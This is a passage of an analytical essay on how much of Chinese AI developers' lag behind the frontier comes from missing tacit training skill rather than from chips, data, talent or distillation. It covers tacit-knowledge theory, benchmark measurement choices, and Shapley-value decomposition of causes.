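# How much of an AI developer's lag comes from missing training skill rather than chips, data or talent

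## What tacit training skill is, and what else can hold a developer back

An AI developer's lag is how many months after the leader its models reach a given level of ability. Observers usually attribute a lag to something they can count, such as chips, or to alleged copying. But training a very large model may also depend on practical skill that engineers pick up by doing the work and that nobody has written down, and a lack of this skill is much harder to see from outside. Philosophers and sociologists of science call such skill tacit knowledge. How much of any lag comes from lacking it is an open question, and answering it requires first distinguishing tacit skill from everything else that can slow a developer down.

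In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. That is close to the seven-month average lag that the research institute Epoch AI reports for Chinese models since 2023. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and test them, but the parameters don't show why the model is behind. There are at least six possible reasons, and several may hold at once.

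A shortage of chips is the most obvious thing that can hold a developer back. The size of a training run, called its training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP, and a company with fewer chips can perform fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, put together. A shortage limits both the size of the final model and the number of ideas a company can test, because AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments.

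Weak data could cause the same delay, since a model learns from the text, code and worked problems its developer has collected and cleaned. A shortage of talent could too, where talent means the number and general ability of a company's researchers. Pay roughly indicates which companies can attract them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American figure is still about double after adjusting for purchasing power.

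A follower may also lack access to a rival's models. With access, it can train on a stronger model's answers to its questions, which is called distillation. The amounts of data are modest by the field's standards. About four billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's earlier model R1, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, September 2026) reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, and that analysts did not think this was the only explanation for the companies' progress.

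The remaining two candidates are both forms of knowledge. Withheld knowledge is know-how that a company has written down and keeps from outsiders. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps could not write down in full.

### How developers make a large model

Work on a model starts with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to reduce its error, called the loss. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one such run in unusual detail. The company, which hosts and builds open models, trained SmolLM3, a small model of 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, which took 384 high-end chips nearly a month. The team had to choose the mixture of text. In the first stage it used about 12% non-English web text, 10% code and 3% mathematics, with English web pages making up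 the rest. It saved its best mathematics and code for later stages, when good data has more effect.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, then often train it on judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. Developers rely on large-scale reinforcement learning particularly for reasoning ability. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can explain followers' progress, because a follower still has to build the practice environments and run the training itself.

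Before any of the expensive steps, engineers do small trial runs, or ablations, in which they change one thing and see whether the result improves. Hugging Face's trials for SmolLM3 used 100 billion tokens, under a hundredth of the final run. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that about 80% of the experiments for Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2, used a model of 8 billion parameters. About 19% used one of 70 billion, and only a handful used the full 405 billion. The team also evaluated around a thousand saved versions of its models. Outsiders eventually read the recipe, a description of the architecture, data mix, settings and order of steps that developers kept after this testing.

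### Where unwritten skill could enter

Much of what Hugging Face's team dealt with while training SmolLM3 would never have appeared in a recipe. Two days and about one trillion tokens into the main run, the logs looked normal, with the loss falling and test scores rising. But the team had kept intermediate versions of its previous, smaller model, and when it compared the two at the same stage of training, the new model was doing worse. The cause was a bug in how the engineers had split the model across chips. Each part had received the same random seed, so starting values that should have been independent were correlated. The team fixed the code and started again. Hugging Face estimates that if it had carried on, it would have finished with a model about as good as the old one at almost twice the training cost. An outsider who saw only the finished model and its cost would have concluded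 that the company needed more chips.

The episode also shows that small experiments can mislead. The trial runs had contained the same bug, yet their results had made sense. Published findings can mislead too. Earlier research recommended a mixture with 25% code, but when Hugging Face tried that proportion, its model's scores on English tests fell, so it settled on 10%. No team can test everything, so somebody has to decide which results will carry over to a run a hundred times longer. The most extreme cases are what engineers call "yolo runs", large runs that gamble on changes nobody has fully tested. Interconnects describes managing them well as a coveted skill.

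Other faults appear only at full scale. Within hours of the start of SmolLM3's full training run, training speed collapsed. The causes were partly storage and partly the software that fed data to the chips. That software built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, and the trial runs had been too short to expose the problem. The engineers replaced the software, and the loss curve became slightly noisier. A newcomer might have ignored the noise, but it "rang a bell" for this team, which some years earlier had chased a bug that put neighbouring passages of one document in the same batch. The replacement software had the same defect.

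Judging data also seems to take experience. The team once fine-tuned a model on a dataset that looked excellent, then found by chatting with the model that it answered "How are you?" with equations. Training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training data.

These stories come from a team describing its own work on a model far smaller than those at the frontier, and the team found and fixed the seed bug within a day of noticing the shortfall. They show that this kind of know-how exists and where in the process it matters, but they don't show how many months a less practised team would have lost. Tunstall, a contributor to the playbook, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper, yet the playbook records many of them in writing. Whether reading them can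 make an outsider competent is a general question about tacit knowledge that predates computing.

### Tacit, codified and withheld knowledge

The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its name. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) starts with the observation that people can cycle or swim without being able to say how they keep their balance or stay afloat. He extends the point to expert perception. A medical student can learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher. An engineer quoted in the playbook makes a similar comparison for model training, likening loss curves to heartbeat patterns, some healthy and some worrying.

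Polanyi anticipated the objection that a good enough manual would solve the problem, and answered that instructions never fully define what the pupil has to do. He granted that observers can break a skill into parts and that this analysis helps in teaching. But the pupil still has to work out the rest by intelligent effort, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was unable to say. On this view, a manual shortens the time a beginner needs to learn a skill but doesn't remove the need to learn it through practice.

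The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how physicists learn to build lasers and measure crystals, wanted a definition of tacit knowledge usable in the field. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines it as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot pass on, or have not passed on, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. The paper's five kinds of tacit knowledge range between what scientists cannot convey in those forms and what they could but have not.

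- Concealed knowledge consists of tricks of the trade that the expert keeps back, or that a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience arises where the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what one can convey by pointing but not by words or pictures.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters although neither party knows it.
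- Uncognizable knowledge resembles the command of a native language, which speakers acquire without ever learning how they do it.

Model training offers plausible examples of most of these. Hugging Face's trouble with the data-feeding software comes close to the unrecognised kind. Its previous model had trained smoothly on a different component, and the team didn't realise it had never used the new one at scale until the new one failed.

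Collins later regrouped tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, such as knowing how to balance, and has little to do with training models. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins argues that nobody can make this kind explicit, as far as we can now foresee. He gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Judging when a model is good enough to release might be similar, though this is conjecture.

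Collins classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge because, to a learner, they feel like any other missing know-how that has to be picked up by spending time with somebody who has it. That grouping is too broad for explaining a lag, because it combines knowledge that could be stolen with knowledge that could not. A thief who copied every document and line of code in a leading company would get all its codified knowledge, meaning everything it had set down in a form that others can read, including what it had withheld. *How useful is the information you get*, written by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists things that probably belong in this withheld category, including the proportions in which companies mix their data, the methods they use to shape a model's character, and OpenAI's early work on reasoning, which existed by November 2023 and became public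 in September 2024. The thief would still lack an engineer's tacit sense that a slightly noisy curve means trouble.

The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is less clear than the thought experiment makes it look. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that secrets are instructive because they expose how ambiguous that division is. In code, for example, a stable set of default settings reflects what other people learned from years of failures, and a developer who copies the defaults benefits without understanding them. Hugging Face recommends this to newcomers, and notes that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, built its model Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published architecture. Employees who leave take both kinds of knowledge with them, so a company that improves after hiring from a rival may have gained secrets, skill or both.

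The tacit share of training skill also changes over time. Collins describes several ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine: people learn it through contact with those who can already do it, science explains it, or someone packages it so that users no longer need the skill. Interconnects estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, which gives a rough idea of how much documentation can save. Collins also observes that a developing science keeps producing new experiments that nobody fully understands yet. If the same holds for AI, a follower can use software to do what required tacit skill a year earlier, while the leader gains new tacit skill from a larger training run.

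### Talent and experience

Tacit training skill is distinct from talent, though both reside in people. A brilliant physicist who joins an AI company adds to its talent immediately but adds nothing to its experience of large training runs. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Neither of Hugging Face's claims rests on a controlled comparison, but if the second is right, headcount is not what holds most followers back at that level. Practice also requires chips, so a company short of compute will get less of it.

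Some of the skill may belong to groups rather than individuals. Interconnects reports that organisations can do a lot of good small-scale research and still fail at "being able to put it together", typically because teams compete to get their own contribution into the final model or because managers overrule the experimental results. A company could therefore hire excellent, experienced people and still lack the working habits that made them effective elsewhere. This fits Collins's interest in what groups know.

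### Which policies act on which cause

Governments and companies already act on these causes separately, whether or not they can measure them separately. Export controls restrict access to chips, and blocking suspicious accounts restricts distillation. Internal secrecy and defences against theft protect withheld knowledge but do little to protect tacit skill, which isn't written down in files that could be stolen. Noncompete contracts and other limits on hiring slow the movement of both talent and experience.

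In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, under simultaneous pressure from export controls, still-maturing domestic chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens as predicted, nobody will be able to work out from its size alone which pressure was responsible or what would happen if the pressures eased. A lagging developer that lacked only chips could close most of the gap soon after getting them, but one that also lacked practice would have to devote some of the new chips to learning how to use them.

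## How large the measured lags are, and how the yardstick changes them

Dividing a lag among chips, data and skill requires a figure for the total lag, and published figures differ by several months. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was about five weeks behind the American leaders by one reasonable method and about six months behind by another. Most of the difference comes from which tests people use and which dates they count from.

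### From scores to months

Analysts measure a lag by counting the months between the dates when the leader and the follower first reached the same test score. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, instead averaged a set of popular reasoning tests and found that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months.

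Leaders seldom release a model with exactly the follower's score, so anyone measuring the lag has to choose which neighbouring model to count from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for model capability. The ECI comes from a statistical model that assigns each AI model one underlying ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. This lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks. Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Fitting smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

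For its own averages, Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day in a period. The lag grows by one day each day between a follower's releases and drops when the follower releases a better model. A lag measured on release day, like those for Kimi K3, will therefore usually be lower than a daily average.

All these figures are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If both improve at constant rates and are *G* points apart, the backward-looking lag is *G* divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is *G* divided by the follower's rate. In July, scaling01 estimated these rates at 25 ECI points a year for Anthropic and 13.8 for Moonshot. At those rates, an 8-point gap is a backward-looking lag of just under four months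 and a forward-looking lag of seven months.

The target for the actual forecast was Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI of 161 and which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. Moonshot's trend line reaches that level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic's release. The less steep line through the best Chinese models from any company reaches it in March 2027, 11 months after the release. These dates assume that past trends continue, but a single unusually good model could break those trends.

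### The main series

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with individual lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model overtook until May 2024. For this series, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one ECI point. When its data end, around December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

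For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months in October 2025. The average for 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months, but under a lenient rule. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's would lengthen the lag to six months on the same benchmarks.

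Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so it seems odd that the measured lag is three months for open models but seven for Chinese models over almost the same years. This is partly because American open models, chiefly Meta's Llama series, were ahead of the Chinese ones until mid-2024. Differences in the matching rule may explain some of the rest.

Lags also vary by subject. On cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), as the best open model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's July estimate is a range because the lag differed between two kinds of task. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched an Anthropic model from February on narrow tasks, but only one from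 the previous November on multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the lag on narrow tasks at 4.3 months across 70 tests.

The US government's results for the same model also vary by the ability tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability close to that of a model released only four months before it. For Kimi K3, the government testers published no lag in months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested only its cyber ability and found it well short of the leaders. In a 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

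Analysts also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. Cloutier and colleagues split the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and found that open models caught up about twice as fast in each era as in the one before. In the latest era, open models matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after six months. On a different set of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

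### Public and private tests

Of those 17 benchmarks, nine have public questions and eight are at least partly private. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the other eight.

The obvious explanation is that developers practise for the tests they can see, which they can do without cheating. Cloutier and colleagues say a developer can build reinforcement-learning exercises that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks, and the score will rise faster than the model's usefulness. Kimi K3 may be better than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own composite of public benchmarks, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure probably understates the true gap, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

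Private tests have their own biases, and some of these lengthen the measured lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, but a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores.

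The hosting problem largely doesn't affect April's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model itself on rented chips. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the set-up. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. The eight-month figure comes from a suite that CAISI had fixed in advance, and the gap varies widely between tests in that suite. On three sets of school mathematics competition problems, V4 Pro got 96% or 97%, against 96% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it got 44% against 78%.

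Practising for tests may not explain all six months of that difference, because DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, and any company will lead with its strengths. One of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly, a collection of hacking challenges, is public. Moonshot was similarly selective with Kimi K3. scaling01 points out that its 35 published benchmarks included nothing on cyber skills or very long documents, and little serious mathematics. Choosing favourable subjects shortens the reported lag even if the developer never tuned a model to a test.

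### The October revision of a popular index

In July, the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026), citing public rankings in which Kimi K3 beat or came close to the newest American models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which is widely quoted in the industry and is a weighted average of benchmark scores. scaling01 converted this score into a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

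Artificial Analysis (2026) later changed the index, in September, to give more weight to tests with hidden answers, which it said was to prevent gaming. *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that by late October Kimi K3 scored 44 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had just entered in fourth place with 55, three points behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Three days after that report, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro now scored 46. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from three points to 12, though neither model had changed. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now made up 60% of the index's weight, a majority for the first time.

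The company changed the subjects tested as well as their secrecy. It removed three older tests and added two, a set of scientific research tasks and FrontierCode 2.0, which consists of 132 tasks from real software projects. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, explains that FrontierCode grades a model's code on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, whereas older tests checked only whether the code ran. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5% on it, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, although Gemini was four points ahead on the whole index. In July, Kimi K3 had also come second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work. So private questions do not always lower Chinese models' standing, and nobody can tell from the published totals how much of Kimi's fall came from hiding the answers and how much from harder or different work.

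By early December the gap had widened again, from 12 points to 18. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先* that on version 5.0.2, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads with 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have 62 each, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 47. This time the increase came mainly from new American models, since Kimi's score barely moved. Points do not convert directly into months, however. Calculating the lag would require scores for older American models on the same version, to find the date when one of them first reached 47.

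### Release dates

All the lags so far are measured between release dates, which can be long after the models were finished. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The lag between completion dates equals the lag between release dates plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. The 14 months that Chinese developers needed to overtake GPT-4 would become about 21 if the Chinese company released its model as soon as it was ready. Outsiders rarely know the follower's delay, so they usually have to guess the correction.

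Kimi K3's lag depends heavily on the starting date. On the July index the lag is 1.2 to 1.6 months, because Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and 49 days after it released the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside organisations had been using Mythos Preview, from which Anthropic probably derived Fable 5, since 7 April. Mythos Preview would very likely have outscored Kimi K3 on the same index, and counting from 7 April makes the lag 3.3 months. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos, though perhaps not the finished one, from 24 February, and counting from then makes the lag 4.7 months.

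Cloutier and colleagues doubt that followers now seem closer because American companies test longer for safety, as some observers suspect, since long delays are not new. They estimate that Fable 5 was released about 114 days after Mythos finished training, roughly half the wait for GPT-4. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies sometimes never release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons, and a model without public scores cannot enter the index.

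Commercial decisions also affect the dates in other ways. After GPT-4, OpenAI concentrated on making its models cheaper and faster, and the frontier hardly rose. When the leader's score barely changes, a follower that scores only slightly lower can be measured as a year behind. More recently, the two leading American companies have together released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era that Cloutier and colleagues studied, so their published results now follow their internal progress more closely.

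Followers also choose when to announce their models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the downloadable weights by 4 November. The 12-point gap in version 5 of the index depends on counting K3.1 Pro as an open model because of that promise. 杨 notes that the best models whose weights were already out scored 32. That was 26 points behind the leader.

### Compared with a plausible tacit share

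The table shows the shortest and longest published lags for three recent Chinese models.

| Follower | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months, on benchmarks its developer chose | 8 months, on a US government suite |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 months or less, by its developer's account of its coding | about 7 months, on simulated network attacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 months, on the July version of a public index | 6.1 months, on ECI trend lines |

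In each row, changing the yardstick changes the measured lag by about five or six months. If the true lag is seven months and missing tacit skill causes half of it, which would be a very large share for one cause among six, then missing skill accounts for three and a half months. A researcher who measured one developer on a public index and another on a private suite could easily find a difference of that size between two companies whose engineers were equally skilled.

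Using the same test on the same day for both companies removes much of this error, but not all of it, because one company may have tuned its model to that test more than the other. The choice of test may also determine which part of the training process gets measured. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged Moonshot's model to be at least four months behind and more likely six, with its post-training closer to the frontier than its pretraining. If that is right, a test that depends mostly on post-training will show a shorter lag for Moonshot than one that depends on pretraining, and both measurements can be accurate.

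## Why the causes of a lag cannot simply be added up

Suppose everyone agreed on how to measure lag, and a developer was six months behind the leader. An analyst might estimate how many of those months came from a shortage of chips, correct for distillation, and attribute the rest to missing skill. But modest changes in the inputs move the answer by several months. The method also depends on the causes being independent, which they almost certainly aren't.

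### A formula for the lag

Chips and know-how need a common unit before anyone can compare them, and researchers usually choose effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as training compute multiplied by a gain in efficiency. A company that learns to get the same model from half the compute has, in effect, doubled its supply of chips. If the leader's effective compute grows at a steady rate, any gap in effective compute corresponds to a length of time:

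*lag in years = log₁₀(gap in effective compute) ÷ yearly growth of the frontier in powers of ten*

The gap is the number of times more effective compute the leader has than the follower. A simple model splits it into three factors:

*gap = compute gap × skill deficit ÷ gain from distillation and copying*

The compute gap is how many times more training compute the leader uses than the follower. The skill deficit is an efficiency factor. A follower with a deficit of 2 needs twice as much compute as the leader for the same result, because its engineers use compute less efficiently. Distillation and copying reduce the compute the follower needs. This last term should count only what the follower gains beyond what the leader gains, because leaders copy too. Epoch AI notes that the big companies still follow the academic literature and can borrow ideas from open models.

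These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the frontier grows tenfold a year, so a tenfold gap equals a 12-month lag. The follower has a tenth of the frontier's compute, but its measured lag is only six months, which corresponds to a gap of 10^0.5, or about 3.16. The skill deficit must then equal 3.16 times the gain from distillation and copying, divided by ten.

| Assumed gain from distillation and copying | Implied skill deficit | Months of lag due to skill |
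|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.95 | about 0 |
| 5× | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10× | 3.2 | 6 |

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation gives a gain of several times but probably not ten, which fits the first two rows and most of the range between the second and the third. A follower with the same chips and the same measured lag could therefore owe none of that lag to missing skill, or more than half of it. If the gain were only twofold, the lag due to skill would be minus 2.4 months, meaning that the follower used its compute better than the leader did. That is possible, since a shortage of chips pushes engineers to use them more efficiently. It could equally mean that the analyst overestimated the compute gap, and the formula cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

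Errors in the other terms carry over just as directly. With tenfold growth a year, the months due to skill equal the measured lag, minus 12 × log₁₀(compute gap), plus 12 × log₁₀(gain from distillation and copying). Measuring the lag as eight months instead of six adds two months to the skill term. If the lag is between four and eight months, the compute gap between eightfold and twelvefold, and the gain between threefold and tenfold, the skill term could be anywhere from about minus three months to plus nine.

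Tenfold growth is also a convenient round number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that AI training becomes 3, 3.5 or 10 times more efficient each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 4.1-fold a year for growth in the training compute of notable models. Multiplying the two gives a frontier that grows between 12-fold and 41-fold a year. At 41-fold, a six-month lag corresponds to a 6.4-fold gap, and the middle row of the table rises from 2.4 months to 3.8.

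The name "skill deficit" is also misleading. The model has three factors, but a developer can fall behind for at least six reasons, and the skill deficit includes every cause that the other two factors omit. Weaker data, fewer able researchers and ignorance of a rival's secret recipe would all raise it. So even the bottom row of the table wouldn't prove that tacit skill accounted for six months of the lag.

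Some calculations make the opposite mistake and assume there is no skill deficit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares rich and poor developers by multiplying each one's raw compute by the same growth in algorithmic and data efficiency. This is convenient for studying the effect of money, but it fixes the skill deficit at 1. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, the author concedes having made a similar assumption in an earlier paper, that all companies have equally good software at any one time, and calls it "clearly false". One critic has argued that correcting the assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

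### When the order matters

In the formula, logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the middle row of the table, chips put the follower 12 months behind, skill adds 2.4 months, and distillation and copying subtract 8.4, leaving a lag of six months. Removing the skill deficit would save 2.4 months whether or not the follower had already received more chips.

That holds only if skill is worth the same at every level of compute. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that a follower is six months behind because it lacks both chips and skill. More chips alone would save two months and more skill alone would save one, but both together would save all six, so three of the six months depend on having both. An analyst would therefore credit skill with four months if the chips are added first, but with only one if the skill is added first.

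Game theorists have a standard way of dividing a joint product, the Shapley value. It imagines the players joining a team one at a time and gives each player the average of what they add over all possible orders of joining. With two causes there are only two orders, so skill gets the average of one and four, or 2.5 months. Chips get the average of two and five, or 3.5, and the shares add up to six. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, used the same idea as a general framework for dividing up measures such as inequality. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, work through a case in which two inputs have a joint effect, and each input receives exactly half of it. They also list four properties that no other rule has in combination:

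- the shares add up to the whole
- the order of removal makes no difference
- an input with no effect gets nothing
- the shares respond linearly when the outcome is rescaled or combined with another

AI researchers already use Shapley values to divide progress over time among its causes. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes roughly 30% to 55% of the improvement between pairs of image-recognition models to growth in compute, and about as much to better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds, more tentatively, that compute has contributed more than algorithms since 2014. Both papers use Shapley values because their models are nonlinear, so the shares can't be calculated from a simple ratio of coefficients.

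The Shapley value divides the months fairly among the causes, but the shares don't predict what would happen if the follower fixed one of them. No action in the example saves 2.5 months. Calculating the shares also takes information that observers seldom have. Two causes require four lags: the actual one, and those with more chips, with more skill and with both. Six causes require 64 lags, and each cause's contribution is averaged over the 720 orders in which the causes could be fixed. Observers can see only one of the 64 lags at a time in a real company, so they have to estimate the rest with a model, and the shares are only as good as that model.

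It is uncertain how strongly chips and know-how interact in practice, but one set of experiments offers some evidence. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which current models are built on. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017's models puts the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. A developer with more chips would therefore gain more from the better design. The result may not hold at the frontier, because the largest models tested had only 29 million parameters. Architecture also differs from practical skill in that it is published and any follower can copy it. But if practical skill behaves the same way, a company with few chips would gain little from it.

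Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of a developer's algorithms and *T* its training compute, and suppose capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. A developer that starts with both at 1 has a capability of 1. Making its algorithms ten times better changes nothing, while using ten times more compute raises capability to 10. Doing both raises it to 100.

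Improvements can also overlap, so that their combined effect is smaller than their separate effects suggest. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from several changes one at a time, and multiplying these predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute. The actual saving from all the changes together was 7.9-fold. On a frontier that grows tenfold a year, those savings correspond to 16 months and just under 11 months of growth, so adding up the separate gains would overstate the total by about five months. Nobody knows which kind of interaction dominates between researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far labour can substitute for experimental compute, and they call it inconclusive.

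### Two questions about skill

The one-month and four-month figures in the example measure different things, and both are useful. The follower would still be four months behind if it had everything the leader has except skill, but it would gain one month if it acquired the skill today and nothing else changed. A government considering whether to relax its chip controls needs the four-month figure, because that is the lead that would remain. A government worried about experienced engineers leaving for a rival that remains short of chips needs the one-month figure. Without knowing which of the two an estimate of "the share due to skill" measures, either government could be wrong by a factor of four.

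Copying complicates both figures, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a rivalry between two countries in which the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader each month. If the leader stopped, the amount absorbed would shrink each month, and the follower would have to close the last part of the gap through its own research alone. A follower six months behind would therefore need more than six months to catch up. Gan uses a figure of 12 months, taken from a published scenario.

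In a simplified version of the model with constant research speeds, the ratio of catch-up time to lag can be used to calculate how much of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's knowledge. Let *u* be the speed of absorption divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Then catch-up time divided by lag equals (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*, and absorption supplies *u* ÷ (1 + *u*) of the progress. If catch-up time is 12 months, that share is 94% for a lag of four months, 80% for six and 58% for eight. Gan says the share in the full model is implied by the model, not directly measured.

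If copying works roughly this way, the gain from distillation and copying in the lag formula isn't constant. Giving a follower more skill narrows the gap and leaves it less to copy, so its lag shrinks by less than expected. A fixed allowance for copying, estimated when the gap was wide, would be too large once the gap has narrowed.

### How the causes produce one another

In real companies, chips and skill help to produce each other, but so far we have treated them as quantities that could be supplied to the follower independently.

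More chips give engineers more practice at training models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released. The final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI. The rest went to experiments, generating data, unreleased models and other research, from which engineers learn what works.

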